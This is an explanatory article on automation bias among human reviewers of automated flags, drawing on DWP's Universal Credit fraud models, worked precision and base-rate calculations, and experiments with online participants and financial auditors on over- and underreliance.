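# Overreliance on automated flags by human reviewers, and the training of auditors to question them

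## What an automated flag is and what its reviewer must decide

An automated flag is a mark that software puts on a case, a transaction or a person so that a human reviewer will look at it. Tax offices, benefit agencies, audit firms and the bodies that check public spending use flags because they hold far more records than their staff can read. The reviewer decides what to do about the flag, such as whether to pay a claim, query an invoice or open an inquiry. Organisations often cite this human decision as protection against the software's mistakes. It protects people only if reviewers can tell wrong flags from right ones, and people tend to give automated output more weight than the evidence for it deserves, a tendency psychologists call automation bias.

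### From raw data to a decision

One example comes from Universal Credit, Britain's main benefit for people of working age. New claimants who cannot wait for their first payment can ask for an advance on it. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays the benefit, made 1.4 million such advances in 2024–25, worth £0.8 billion. Since May 2022 it has used a statistical model to flag requests that may be fraudulent. Much of the public information about the process comes from DWP's transparency record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, and the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025).

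The chain starts with raw data, here the details in a claimant's application. Software turns them into features, the input variables that the model uses. Some features copy an answer directly, while others are calculated, such as age from a date of birth. Choosing and calculating features is called feature engineering. DWP has disclosed that the model uses age, but it has withheld its account of how it collected and cleaned the data. It has therefore withheld most of the data's provenance, which is the record of where the data came from, why they were collected and how they were processed before use.

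The model combines the features into a score, here an estimated probability that the request is fraudulent. DWP trained the model by fitting it to past requests whose outcomes the department knew. The known outcome of a past request, such as "fraud found", is called its label.

Someone must choose the threshold score above which the software flags a request and refers it to a caseworker. A lower threshold catches more fraud but also delays payments to more honest claimants. DWP pauses the payment until the caseworker has reviewed the available information and approved or declined the request. The caseworker does not see the score or learn that a model made the referral. DWP also refers some requests that the model scored as low risk, so the caseworker can infer little from the referral itself. DWP entered "N/A" for required training in the transparency record.

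DWP uses the results of these reviews to update the model. DWP's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), counts a referral as correct when the caseworker denied payment. The label is therefore a reviewer's decision, which may be wrong. If a caseworker refuses an honest claimant because the model referred the request, the assessment counts the mistake as a correct referral, and retraining on it may make the next version refer more people like that claimant.

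### Rules, matches and models

Many flags come from fixed rules, which are simpler than trained models. A fixed rule is a condition that a person wrote down. The most basic example in the National Audit Office's *Using data analytics to tackle fraud and error* (2025) is a check that a public body paid a supplier only once. A reviewer can read such a rule and see why it raised a flag. If two payments share a supplier, a date and an amount, for example, the reviewer has to find out whether the second was a duplicate or paid for a second delivery.

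Rules can also come from data analysis. In Targeted Case Review, a DWP programme that rechecks existing Universal Credit claims, analysts look for activity, behaviour or circumstances that suggest a higher risk of error and turn them into rules for allocating cases to staff. The department may replace this method. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026), it was testing an AI model in November 2026 to choose claims for these reviews, with staff still making all the decisions.

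Data matching compares two or more datasets to find records that refer to the same person and reveal inconsistencies between them. The National Fraud Initiative, a two-yearly British exercise, cross-checks data including payroll records, electoral registers and housing benefit claims. Audit Scotland's *National fraud exercise saves millions* (2026) put its results in Scotland since 2024 at £21.7 million. A typical match might show that a person who claims housing benefit as unemployed also appears on a council's payroll. The cause could be fraud, an old payroll file, or two people with the same name and birthday. The Cabinet Office's *National Fraud Initiative privacy notice additional information* tells participants to assume neither fraud nor error until somebody has investigated. Untidy records can also cause matches to be missed. On a visit to a DWP service centre, the National Audit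 Office found that staff could enter an address in several formats, which made it harder to match records of the same claimant.

The condition in a trained model, such as the one for advances, comes from fitting the model to data, and a reviewer may not be able to read it. Models also flag things other than suspected fraud. DWP uses one to mark messages from Universal Credit claimants to their case managers that may indicate a risk of harm. The software calculates a weight from the words in a message and adds an urgent flag if the weight passes a threshold. DWP's *Urgent Journal Messages* explains that case managers can remove the flag or add their own. PublicTechnology's *DWP deploys algorithm for UC journals to detect risk of harm* (2025) reported that case managers' flags can be used to retrain the model.

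Large systems combine these methods. HM Revenue & Customs, the British tax authority, has a network analytics tool that joins more than 100 datasets to help it decide which taxpayers to investigate first, according to Civil Service World's *Five lessons*.

### Caseworkers and auditors

A benefit caseworker decides one person's claim, often within a day or so and with the claimant's rent depending on it. An auditor checks accounts, claims or spending for which other people are responsible. Financial auditors come from an outside firm and give an opinion on an organisation's accounts, so the flags they review usually mark ledger entries or transactions. Internal auditors examine the controls of the organisation they work for. Tax auditors are officials who check tax returns. Public auditors examine how public bodies spend money. The independent body that does this for a whole country is its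 supreme audit institution, such as the National Audit Office in the United Kingdom.

Auditing standards require auditors to keep a questioning mind and test the evidence critically, a duty called professional scepticism. These standards do not bind benefit caseworkers, who work under benefit law and their department's instructions.

Some auditors use flagging systems in their own work. Digital Watch's *OECD finds audit institutions are building AI capacity but struggling to scale* summarises a paper for which the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, consulted 15 public audit institutions. Of these, 87% had at least one AI tool in production, though many of the tools were small or still being tested. Some were used for anomaly detection, which means searching procurement and financial data for records that look unlike the rest. An auditor who receives a flagged payment must then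 decide whether that payment is improper.

Other auditors examine the system itself, as the National Audit Office did with DWP's model. The office reviewed how the department chose, checked and reported on referrals, and pointed to evidence that the model referred too many older claimants and too many people who were not UK nationals. Such an audit covers thousands of flags at once and may never determine whether any single flag was right.

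### How a review fails

Overreliance means following an automated system when it is wrong. The reviewer may act on a wrong flag, which is a commission error, or miss a problem because the system did not flag it, which is an omission error. People can trust the absence of a flag as easily as they trust a flag. Underreliance means rejecting or ignoring the system when it is right, as when a caseworker who has seen twenty false alarms in a row dismisses the twenty-first referral, which is a real fraud.

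These errors come from how a reviewer reads an output, and they can occur however good the model is. In *Bias in the Loop*, Ugale (2026) separates them from flaws in the model and argues that agencies have to plan for both, because people making decisions under pressure predictably rely too heavily on risk scores.

### A worked example

Suppose an agency receives 100,000 claims and 1% of them are improper. That 1% is the base rate, the share of all cases that have the problem the system is meant to detect. The system flags 80% of the improper claims and 5% of the proper ones.

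| | Improper | Proper | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 800 | 4,950 | 5,750 |
| Not flagged | 200 | 94,050 | 94,250 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

Of 5,750 flags, 800 are right. The share of flagged cases that really have the problem is the precision, here 13.9%. If *b* is the base rate, *s* the share of improper claims that the system catches and *f* the share of proper claims that it wrongly flags, then

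$$\text{precision} = \frac{s\,b}{s\,b + f\,(1-b)} = \frac{0.8 \times 0.01}{0.8 \times 0.01 + 0.05 \times 0.99} \approx 0.139$$

If the base rate halves to 0.5% and the software stays the same, the system catches 400 of the 500 improper claims and wrongly flags 4,975 of the other 99,500. Precision drops to 7.4%, so a flag is about half as likely to be correct as before. A reviewer who learned how far to trust the system last year, or in another office, may therefore trust it far too much or too little today.

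The flags in the first version are useful evidence. Before the system runs, the odds that a given claim is improper are 1 to 99. A flag multiplies them by *s/f*, which is 16, so the odds become 16 to 99. A flagged claim is therefore still about six times as likely to be proper as improper. The system's accuracy, the share of all claims that it sorts correctly, is 94.9%, while software that never flagged anything would score 99%. A reviewer who took the system's accuracy for the chance that a flag is right could easily be misled.

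Real agencies seldom publish the numbers needed for this calculation. DWP reports that caseworkers confirm fraud 2.9 times as often among the advances model's high-risk cases as in a random sample. The model's precision would be 2.9% if the rate in the random sample were 1%, and 58% if it were 20%. In October 2026 the Conservative MP Ben Spencer in effect asked for the precision when he asked what proportion of the claims that AI models had referred for investigation were upheld. The minister gave no figure and replied that the department does not use these models to refer claims directly for fraud investigation (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). That answer is compatible with the use of the advances model, because the model sends its referrals to caseworkers for review.

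A model's precision can also differ between groups. DWP's model was 2.8 times as likely to refer claimants aged 55 to 65 as those aged 35 to 44, and the older group's referrals were only 0.58 times as likely to be correct. A caseworker who trusted every referral equally would be too suspicious of the older group.

The base rate depends on what counts as a problem. In 2024–25 DWP staff found 20% of the claims selected by rules for Targeted Case Review to be incorrect, compared with 24% in a random sample of Universal Credit claims. The department says the comparison is limited because the random exercise counted any error of 10p or more, while the reviews looked for larger sums. The National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026) measures the problem by value and puts overpayments at 8.5% of Universal Credit spending in 2025–26. That figure covers fraud, honest mistakes by claimants and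 mistakes by officials, so a flag can correctly identify an overpayment even when the claimant has not committed fraud.

The reviewer has to separate the 800 correct flags from the 4,950 wrong ones. This takes evidence the software lacked, such as a payslip, a tenancy agreement or a phone call to the claimant, because rereading the fields the system has already scored will not help much. The reviewer also has to be willing to let that evidence overturn the flag. Even fairly careful reviewers make many errors. If they uphold one in ten of the wrong flags and dismiss one in ten of the correct ones, they uphold 495 wrong flags and 720 correct ones, so about 41% of the people they act against have done nothing improper. If the agency trains its next model on those decisions, 495 of its 1,215 "improper" labels are false.

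None of this work finds the 200 improper claims that the system missed. They are among 94,250 unflagged claims, so a reviewer who checked 1,000 of those at random would expect to find about two. The search is slow, but without some check of this kind an agency has little idea how much its system misses. DWP does this for advances by sending caseworkers a random sample of the requests that its model scored as low risk.

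## Why reviewers accept wrong flags, and how this is measured

Research on automation bias began in aircraft cockpits. In 1992 the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues gave pilots a simulated engine fire and an automated checklist that advised them to shut down the healthy engine. Three-quarters of the pilots did so, although other cockpit instruments contradicted the advice. A quarter of pilots with a traditional checklist made the same mistake. Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues later described automation bias as using automated cues instead of actively searching for information. They divided the resulting errors into commissions, such as shutting down the wrong engine, and omissions, such as missing a drift in altitude because the autopilot gave no alert.

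*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) finds two explanations in this literature. One is that people save mental effort by following the machine's cue instead of searching for evidence, and the other is that they trust the machine more than its record justifies. The paper accordingly distinguishes weak automation bias, in which a person follows the cue without checking readily available contrary evidence, from strong automation bias, in which the person has seen that evidence and follows the cue anyway. Getting caseworkers to open a payslip that contradicts a flag therefore addresses only the weak form, since those who show the strong form have already read the payslip and sided with the software.

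Both forms require that contrary evidence was available. If a caseworker refuses an honest claimant when nothing on file contradicts the flag, the refusal is a mistake but not evidence of automation bias.

### Measuring overreliance

Agreement with the software is weak evidence of overreliance by itself. A reviewer who upholds 95% of flags may be approving them without checking, or the software may be right 95% of the time. Even in a single case, agreement doesn't show that the flag influenced the reviewer, who might have reached the same conclusion alone.

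Many experiments therefore ask people to judge each case unaided, then show them the software's answer and ask for a final decision. von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, used a version of this method that Schemmer and colleagues had proposed. It counts a case as overreliance only if the person was right at first, the software was wrong and the person switched. This gives two rates:

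$$\text{overreliance rate} = \frac{\text{cases where the person switched to the software's wrong answer}}{\text{cases where the person was right at first and the software was wrong}}$$

$$\text{underreliance rate} = \frac{\text{cases where the person kept a wrong answer}}{\text{cases where the person was wrong at first and the software was right}}$$

Suppose a financial auditor classifies 100 payments as proper or improper, first alone and then with the software's answer on the screen. The numbers are invented.

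| Software | Auditor alone | Payments | What the auditor does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 20 | Switches on 8, keeps 12 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | Keeps all 10 |
| Right | Wrong | 25 | Switches on 10, keeps 15 |
| Right | Right | 45 | Keeps all 45 |

The overreliance rate is 8 out of 20, or 40%, and the underreliance rate is 15 out of 25, or 60%. The auditor's score rises only from 65 correct answers to 67, because the eight bad switches cancel most of the gain from the ten good ones. A study that reported only accuracy would miss both problems.

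The software alone would have scored 70, so this auditor would have done better by following it every time. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) compares the joint score of human and software with the score of either one alone and with the best score possible from combining the information each has. In the example, no combination could score above 90, because both were wrong on ten payments.

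Researchers do not agree on definitions or terms. If every acceptance of a wrong answer counts as overreliance, whatever the person thought beforehand, the auditor's rate rises from 40% to 60%, because the ten payments that the auditor and the software both got wrong now count too. When a person switches from a wrong answer to the software's right one, most researchers would call this appropriate reliance, but a comparison of terms in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) includes one school that calls it "beneficial over-reliance". Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies with objective measures of appropriate reliance and sorted them into three views of the concept. Comparing overreliance rates across studies therefore requires checking the denominators first.

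Asking for a first judgement also changes the task, since few caseworkers commit to an answer before they see a referral. Researchers can instead compare decisions made with and without the software's advice. Wilson, Sim and colleagues did this in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025) with 528 people who screened job applicants alongside simulated AI models that preferred some races to others. Participants' choices showed little bias when they had no recommendations. When they saw recommendations from a severely biased model, they followed its picks about 90% of the time, according to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025). Together, these results indicate that the recommendations changed people's choices, though they do not identify which ones.

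### Acceptance rates in a working agency

An agency usually has neither first judgements nor a comparison group, but it does have an acceptance rate, the share of flags that its reviewers confirm. If the agency also knows the software's precision, this rate can be strong evidence that reviewers rely too much on the flags.

The system in the opening example raised 5,750 flags, of which 800 were right. Suppose reviewers confirm 60% of them, or 3,450. Even if those include every one of the 800 correct flags, the other 2,650 confirmations must be wrong. At least 77% of the people the agency acts against have then done nothing improper, and the reviewers have upheld more than half of the software's false alarms. No one has to reopen a single file to reach this conclusion. In general, if *a* is the acceptance rate and *p* the precision, and *a* is the larger, then

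$$\text{share of all flags wrongly confirmed} \;\geq\; a - p$$

The same arithmetic can show that reviewers dismiss too many flags. If they confirm only 4% of the flags, or 230, they have dismissed at least 570 correct ones. But an acceptance rate equal to the precision doesn't show that reviewers judged the flags well, because the 800 they confirmed could, in principle, all be wrong.

The flags' precision has to be measured independently of the reviewers' decisions. DWP's fairness assessment calculates it from the caseworkers' own refusals, which makes it identical to the acceptance rate, so comparing the two can never show that caseworkers accept too many flags. For a real test, investigators who do not know the first decision could thoroughly examine a random sample of flagged cases. This would show how many confirmations were wrong, but not how many of those errors the reviewers would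 have made without a flag.

### An experiment with company emissions reports

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Loop: How Humans Evaluate AI-Generated Suggestions*, tested several of the suspected causes at once on 2,784 people. (Ugale's article with the same main title is a separate work.) Participants checked figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' reports on greenhouse gas emissions. These figures are suggested values rather than flags, but reviewers similarly choose whether to accept or reject the software's output.

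Each screen showed a table from a report and a statement attributed to an AI, for example that the company's 2020 Scope 3 emissions were 533. The participant marked the figure as correct or incorrect. Scope 1 covers direct emissions from a company's operations, Scope 2 covers emissions from the electricity it buys, and Scope 3 covers other indirect emissions, such as those from business travel. Experts had already established the correct values. The researchers wrote the "AI" answers by hand so they could choose the position and type of each error. Some wrong answers used the wrong year or scope, some contained a mistyped or invented number, and some broke the rules, listed at the bottom of every screen, for what counts as a valid figure.

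All participants lived in the United States and earned £1.95 through Prolific, a platform that recruits people for online research. After a short tutorial they checked the same ten tables. The researchers assigned them at random to one of eight groups, formed by combining three conditions:

- Half of the participants had to type in the right value whenever they rejected a figure. The others only had to mark it as incorrect.
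- The first three figures were either all correct or all wrong.
- Half of the participants could win a bonus of 75p if they were among the most accurate 10%.

Only the last seven tables counted towards the results, and four of these contained an error. Accepting every table would have scored 43%, and rejecting every table 57%. Participants scored 66% or 68%, depending on whether they had to type in corrections, which is only about ten percentage points better than rejecting everything.

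Having to type the right value made people reject fewer figures, so they let more errors through but also rejected fewer correct figures. Overall accuracy was two points higher in this group, at 68%, but the difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for participants' characteristics and the time they spent. The first three figures made no meaningful difference to later answers, and neither did the bonus. The bonus was a weak test of whether money helps, because a one-in-ten chance of 75p is worth 7.5p on average.

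The type of error mattered far more. Participants caught 82% of mistyped numbers and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or scope, but only 31% of figures that broke the rules. Subject knowledge also affected how well participants judged correct figures. In the BlackBerry table, the AI's figure was right, but recognising this required knowing two methods of counting emissions from bought electricity, and only 21% of participants judged it correctly.

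A week before the task, the researchers had surveyed some participants on their attitudes to AI and automation, using six questions with seven-point scales, and 1,230 of them went on to do the task. Those with a less favourable view of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. Attitudes predicted performance better than sex, age or ethnicity did, and the pattern held after the researchers controlled for these. People who had not taken the survey performed much like those with a more favourable view of AI, which suggests that an ordinary group of online workers leans towards acceptance.

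Researchers cannot randomly assign attitudes to AI, so another trait, such as a habit of careful reading, might explain both the scepticism and the accuracy. The experiment also had no group that read the tables without AI suggestions and did not record participants' first judgements, so its miss rates are not overreliance rates as defined above. A participant who accepted a rule-breaking figure may have deferred to the AI, or may have misunderstood the rule and would have chosen the same figure without AI. The BlackBerry result suggests that misunderstanding was a large part of the problem, because there the same lack of knowledge led people to reject a correct answer.

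### Attention, anchoring and effort

People have little reason to watch a system that is usually right. Parasuraman and Manzey, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), reviewed studies of this inattention, called complacency, and found that it occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for people's attention. They argued that automation bias depends on similar processes. If they are right, reviewers should miss errors because they don't look for them, and should miss more when they are busy with other work or have seen a long run of correct flags.

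There is good evidence that competing tasks contribute to automation bias, but the bias also occurs without them. A 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Jovchevski and colleagues discuss, found it in people with only one task, such as reading an electrocardiogram with computer help. The emissions experiment gives little support to simple inattention as an explanation. Participants spent about 55 seconds on a screen whether they got it right or wrong, though time on a screen is a crude measure of attention.

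There is less evidence on long runs of correct output. In the emissions experiment, three correct figures at the start did not make participants less vigilant, but a caseworker handles thousands of flags. Nourani and colleagues, by contrast, reported in 2021 that people rely more on a system, and make more errors, when they see its strengths before its weaknesses. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) examined 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with changes in behaviour over repeated use. Reviewers may become more deferential with time, grow tired of alerts and ignore them, or learn when the software is reliable. Averaging over all of a trial's cases can make any of these changes look like a fixed effect.

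Another suspected cause is anchoring, in which people's judgements stay close to the first value they see. Unlike inattention, anchoring should affect reviewers who do look at the evidence, and it should be most visible where the software supplies a number, such as a risk score or an estimated overpayment. Reviewers should also do better if they form a view before they see the flag, and experimenters have tested this by changing when the flag appears. In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, wrong AI recommendations made radiologists less accurate at reading mammograms. Anchoring would explain both this and the hiring result, but so would excessive trust. There is a slight hint of anchoring in the emissions experiment, where participants caught figures taken from the wrong cell slightly less often than mistyped numbers. A figure from the wrong cell does appear in the table, so someone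 searching for the AI's number will find it and may stop there.

Effort is the explanation with the most direct experimental support. Mosier and Skitka expected people to accept a cue more often when checking it takes more effort, and Beck and colleagues found fewer rejections when a rejection required extra work. They describe the tendency as weak, and they varied only the work that follows a decision to reject. The effort of finding contrary evidence was the same for everyone. In a benefit office, finding that evidence may mean phoning an employer, and an override may need a written justification. Both take much more work than typing a number, and it is unknown whether the effect grows in proportion.

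### Time, trust and the cost of overriding

Time pressure should strengthen all of these effects, because a hurried reviewer looks at less and has less time to reconsider the software's answer. Rastogi and colleagues found in 2022 that people anchor more when they have less time to decide. In the emissions experiment, slower participants let fewer errors through and were more accurate after the researchers controlled for other differences, but the raw correlation between time and accuracy was close to zero. Participants also set their own pace, so the result may only show that careful people take longer.

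Jovchevski and colleagues would not call it automation bias when people approve whatever the system proposes because their employer has given them an unreasonable workload. This distinction matters when choosing a remedy, because a caseworker with two minutes per referral cannot check a tenancy agreement, however well she understands the model.

If belief in the machine's superiority is the cause, people who think highly of computers should follow more wrong flags, even after seeing contrary evidence. Skitka and colleagues tested this in 2000 and found only a relatively weak link between such beliefs and commission errors. The link had been strong in their earlier work, where participants had all the relevant information in front of them. They explained that belief determines whether people follow a wrong flag when the evidence is easy to see, but vigilance and effort matter more when people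 have to look for it. The emissions experiment fits this account well, since everything participants needed was on one screen and attitudes to AI were the best predictor of who missed the errors.

People can also follow a system they have reason to doubt. During the 2003 Iraq War, operators of the US Army's Patriot missile system shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. Investigators later found that the operators had followed the system's threat classifications even though they had noticed that some of its displays were wrong.

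Some misplaced trust comes from neglecting base rates rather than from awe of machines. Even physicians have mistaken the share of cancers that a mammogram detects for the chance that a woman who tests positive has cancer. In an online experiment, von Felten and colleagues studied how base-rate neglect interacts with a skewed model by asking 46 people to distinguish colds, influenza and dengue fever with an AI's help. When the AI had been trained on data with too many dengue cases, participants became worse at judging when to follow it, because the model's skew and their own neglect of base rates reinforced each other. When it had been trained on balanced data, they got better over time. The study used a small sample of laypeople, but it suggests that reviewers can learn a wrong base rate from working with a skewed system.

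Finally, a reviewer may follow a flag because overriding it is personally risky. If a caseworker pays a flagged claim that later proves fraudulent, there is a record that they overruled the system, but if they refuse an honest claimant, they may never hear of the mistake unless the claimant appeals. If this risk matters, reviewers should uphold flags they privately doubt, and do so more often when managers trace losses back to individual decisions. Auditors can also face the opposite pressure, because having to defend every query to an annoyed client gives them a reason to dismiss correct flags. Reviewers face these pressures however well they understand the model.

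Parasuraman and Manzey's review lists how responsibility is shared as one of the factors that affect automation bias. The emissions experiment could not test this factor because its participants were anonymous and had at most a 75p bonus to lose. They still accepted wrong figures, so fear of blame is not necessary for the error, though it may contribute a good deal. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices, who have no supervisor to answer to in an experiment. Evidence on the consequences reviewers face for overriding flags therefore has to come mainly from people who review flags for a living.

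## Experiments with financial auditors

An automated flag gives a financial auditor a reason to doubt a figure in a company's accounts, so an auditor who dismisses a correct flag usually ends up accepting the client's figure. Professional scepticism applies first to managers' claims, and distrust of software can weaken that scepticism. Several experiments with working auditors have found this kind of underreliance on software.

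### A warning sign in a colleague's charts

*Inheriting vs. Developing Data Analytic Tests and Auditors' Professional Skepticism* (Li, Brazel and colleagues, 2023) tested whether auditors follow up a warning sign less often when someone else built the test that revealed it. This working paper gives the full statistics for a study that the *Journal of Accounting Research* published in 2025. The participants were 173 auditors in the Netherlands with an average of four and a half years' experience.

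Each participant had to judge whether a fictional company's recorded sales were plausible. They estimated what sales should have been, compared this with the books and decided whether the account needed more testing. Earlier sales, budgets, industry trends and related accounts all fitted the recorded growth, but non-financial measures, such as the number of customers, had fallen sharply. Earlier research had found the same mismatch in companies that committed fraud. Participants also had a reason not to follow it up, because the researchers told them all that the work was about to go over budget and that the client's filing deadline was close.

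Most participants saw the data in five charts, which were identical for everyone who had them. The groups differed in what they learned about the charts' origin:

- One group "developed" them. These auditors wrote down which data they would use and where they would get them, read that they had spent many hours on the work, and drew one chart themselves. That chart did not contain the warning sign. The researchers then gave them the finished set.
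- Another group inherited the charts from a colleague called Sam.
- A third group inherited them with a memo from Sam, which listed the hours he had spent choosing sources, collecting data, checking their reliability and making the charts. Half of this group's original design also asked people to imagine being Sam, but this made no difference, so the researchers merged the two versions.

| | Wanted more testing | Would pursue or report the warning sign |
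|---|---|---|
| Developed the charts | 54% | 37% |
| Inherited them | 26% | 21% |
| Inherited them with a memo | 34% | 47% |

The second column counts auditors who said they would test the non-financial measures, ask the client's management about them or tell their own manager.

The difference between 54% and 26% is statistically significant. In a one-tailed test, which looks only for a difference in the predicted direction, a gap this large would arise by chance about 1% of the time. But the groups were small, and the percentages correspond to about 19 of 35 auditors and 9 of 34. On the second measure, the difference between 37% and 21% is just short of significance at the usual 5% level.

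The memo's effect depends on the measure. The rise from 26% to 34% in auditors who wanted more testing is not significant (p = 0.21, one-tailed), and a rough 95% interval for the difference runs from −11 to +26 percentage points. Brazel still called the 34% "substantially better" in NC State's press release, *Study Finds Blind Spot for Some Auditors Who Use Tech-Based Fraud Tests*. The evidence is stronger for the second measure, mentioning a problem to a manager, where the rise from 21% to 47% is significant. Mentioning a problem is much easier than doing extra testing on a job that is about to go over budget, so the memo may have been enough to prompt auditors to speak to a manager but too weak to prompt more testing.

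Another group worked from the underlying data without charts. Of these auditors, 53% would have pursued or reported the warning sign, significantly more than the 21% among those who inherited charts. They also spent longer on the data than the group that developed the charts, about 759 seconds compared with 535.

### Ownership, effort and knowledge of the data

Li and colleagues attribute this experiment's result to the auditors' sense of ownership rather than to their knowledge of where the data came from. They argue that people who build a test feel that it belongs to them, and that this feeling makes them responsible for what it reveals. Auditors who developed the charts rated their ownership at 4.7 on a scale from 0 to 10, compared with 3.6 for those who inherited them. In a statistical analysis, these ratings accounted for part of the difference in additional testing.

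Several results count against the explanation based on knowledge. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they noticed the warning sign, so the failures among auditors who inherited the charts were mostly failures to act on it. The groups also did not differ in how reliable they thought the charts were. If the memo had worked by helping auditors judge the quality of the data, their confidence in the charts should have changed.

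The memo also mixed information about the data with information about effort, because it described Sam's checks of the data's reliability as a number of hours. An auditor might pursue the warning sign because the sources seem sound, or because ignoring a colleague's long work seems disrespectful. Some evidence supports the second explanation. Among auditors who scored high on a test of empathy, the memo raised the share who would pursue or report the sign from 11% to 55%, while among the others the share rose only from 33% to 38%. These subgroups are very small, and the researchers added the comparison after the memo did not show the expected effect on ownership across the whole group.

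A better test of provenance knowledge would give some auditors a memo about only the sources and their known faults, and others a memo about only the hours. It would also include some charts with misleading warning signs. Every auditor in this experiment saw a warning sign that deserved attention, so the results cannot show whether building a test makes auditors better at judging flags or just more eager to pursue them.

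### False alarms and rewards

Auditors also have reason to ignore flags if most earlier ones were false alarms. Barr-Pulliam, Brazel and colleagues (2020), in *Data Analytics and Skeptical Actions*, varied the rate of false alarms in an experiment with practising auditors. When the rate was higher, the auditors showed less professional scepticism when the software identified warning signs. Li and colleagues adapted their case partly from this work.

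Supervisors' evaluations make false alarms more discouraging. Brazel, Gimbar and colleagues (2019), in *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism*, replicated an earlier finding that evaluators reward junior auditors whose scepticism uncovers a misstatement but penalise equally appropriate scepticism that uncovers nothing. They also tried to reduce this outcome effect, but failed.

A small calculation shows how the two problems combine. Suppose a supervisor's approval is worth *g* to an auditor who follows up a flag and finds an error, and disapproval costs *c* when the follow-up finds nothing. If *p* is the precision of the flags, following one up benefits the auditor only when

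$$p\,g > (1-p)\,c \quad\text{or}\quad \frac{g}{c} > \frac{1-p}{p}$$

If half the flags are right, the approval only has to be larger than the disapproval. If 13.9% are right, as at the benefit agency in the opening example, the approval has to be more than six times as large.

The obvious remedy is to reward auditors for appropriate scepticism whether or not they find a misstatement, which removes *c*. Barr-Pulliam and colleagues found that consistent rewards of this kind increased scepticism overall, but not when the rate of false alarms was higher and further investigation was less likely to find a misstatement. So fear of a supervisor's disapproval can't be the whole explanation. The auditors may also have thought the extra work would be wasted.

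The auditors would not necessarily have been wrong to follow up less, since it is reasonable to spend fewer hours on flags that are less likely to be right. How much less depends on what a missed error costs, and a large undetected fraud can cost far more than several fruitless inquiries. The researchers recommend changing the rewards and also calibrating the software to produce fewer false alarms. Teaching auditors to be more persistent would do little if most of the flags they pursued were still false alarms.

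### Evidence from an AI system and from a person

Some auditors give evidence less weight because a machine produced it, a tendency psychologists call algorithm aversion. *Man Versus Machine* (Commerford, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) reports this tendency in auditors who received evidence that contradicted management's estimates. An earlier draft, *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), describes the experiment in detail.

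The participants were 170 auditors from the four largest accounting firms, with about four years' experience. They examined a fictional bank's allowance for loan losses, the amount a bank sets aside for loans that borrowers may not repay. Their firm's evidence suggested that the allowance was too low and that the bank had overstated its earnings by $28 million. Half the participants read that human specialists had produced this evidence, and half read that the firm's AI system had produced it. Both groups saw the same figures and the same description of their reliability. The bank's managers preferred to make no adjustment, and the auditors had to say how large an adjustment they would propose.

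The researchers also varied how the bank had valued the property securing its loans. In the more structured version, the bank applied market data uniformly, although it chose price indices that favoured high values. In the other version, it relied on the judgement of its loan officers and credit analysts. The average proposed adjustments were as follows.

| Source of the audit firm's evidence | Bank used a structured method | Bank relied on staff judgement |
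|---|---|---|
| Human specialists | $19.8 million | $22.1 million |
| AI system | $11.2 million | $19.9 million |

When the bank used a structured method, auditors proposed adjustments that were $8.6 million smaller if the contrary evidence came from AI rather than human specialists. The source made no significant difference when the bank relied on staff judgement. Auditors had a higher opinion of the bank's evidence when its method was structured, whichever source contradicted it, but this led to smaller adjustments only when that source was AI. When asked directly, they said their firm saw the AI system and the human specialists as similarly credible.

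This result is fairly fragile. The researchers excluded 29 people who answered questions about the case wrongly, and with them included, the key statistical interaction was no longer significant. Participants answered those questions after reading different versions of the case, so excluding people based on their answers can also make the groups less comparable. A disputed estimate has no known correct answer, so the experiment shows that auditors treated identical evidence differently, but not exactly how much weight that evidence deserved.

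People in finance do not always prefer the human source. The Wisconsin School of Business describes a study of financial managers, who are on the other side of an audit. At companies that used AI, managers accepted an amount nearly 20% closer to the auditor's recommendation when the audit evidence came from an AI system than when it came from a person. Familiarity may explain some of the contrast between managers and auditors, since only 4% of the auditors in the loan experiment had worked with AI on an audit. Gies College of Business (2025) reported on a later study by two of the same researchers, Commerford and Jenny Ulla, which found that reliance also depends partly on how a firm describes an AI system's ability to adapt.

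### Professional pride

Experienced auditors may discount AI because they feel defensive. In *What's Really Behind AI Aversion in Auditing?*, Peecher, Pietsch and colleagues (2026) argue that auditors become defensive because their firms now praise data analysis skills that many of them lack. In their experiments, highly experienced auditors tended to rank analytical thinking among their strongest skills and advanced data analytics and IT among their weakest.

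The researchers then asked some auditors to write about their strongest skills and others about their weakest. All of them then assessed a discount rate, which converts expected future income into a value today. Management had chosen an aggressive rate, and in every version of the case a valuation specialist pointed this out. The specialist's qualifications and conclusion stayed the same, but in some versions the specialist had relied more heavily on AI.

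Auditors who had written about their weakest skills gave the advice less weight when it relied heavily on AI, and thought the specialist less competent, but those who had written about their strengths did not. Moone (2026) explains in *Study*, a University of Illinois news article, that a second experiment added a neutral group, whose members wrote about their journey to work. Auditors who had written about their strengths gave AI-based advice more weight than this neutral group did.

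The auditors who discounted the AI's advice were also more willing to accept management's aggressive estimate, so their distrust of AI made them less sceptical of the client. That distrust had little to do with the quality of the advice, since a few minutes of writing about an unrelated skill could remove it.

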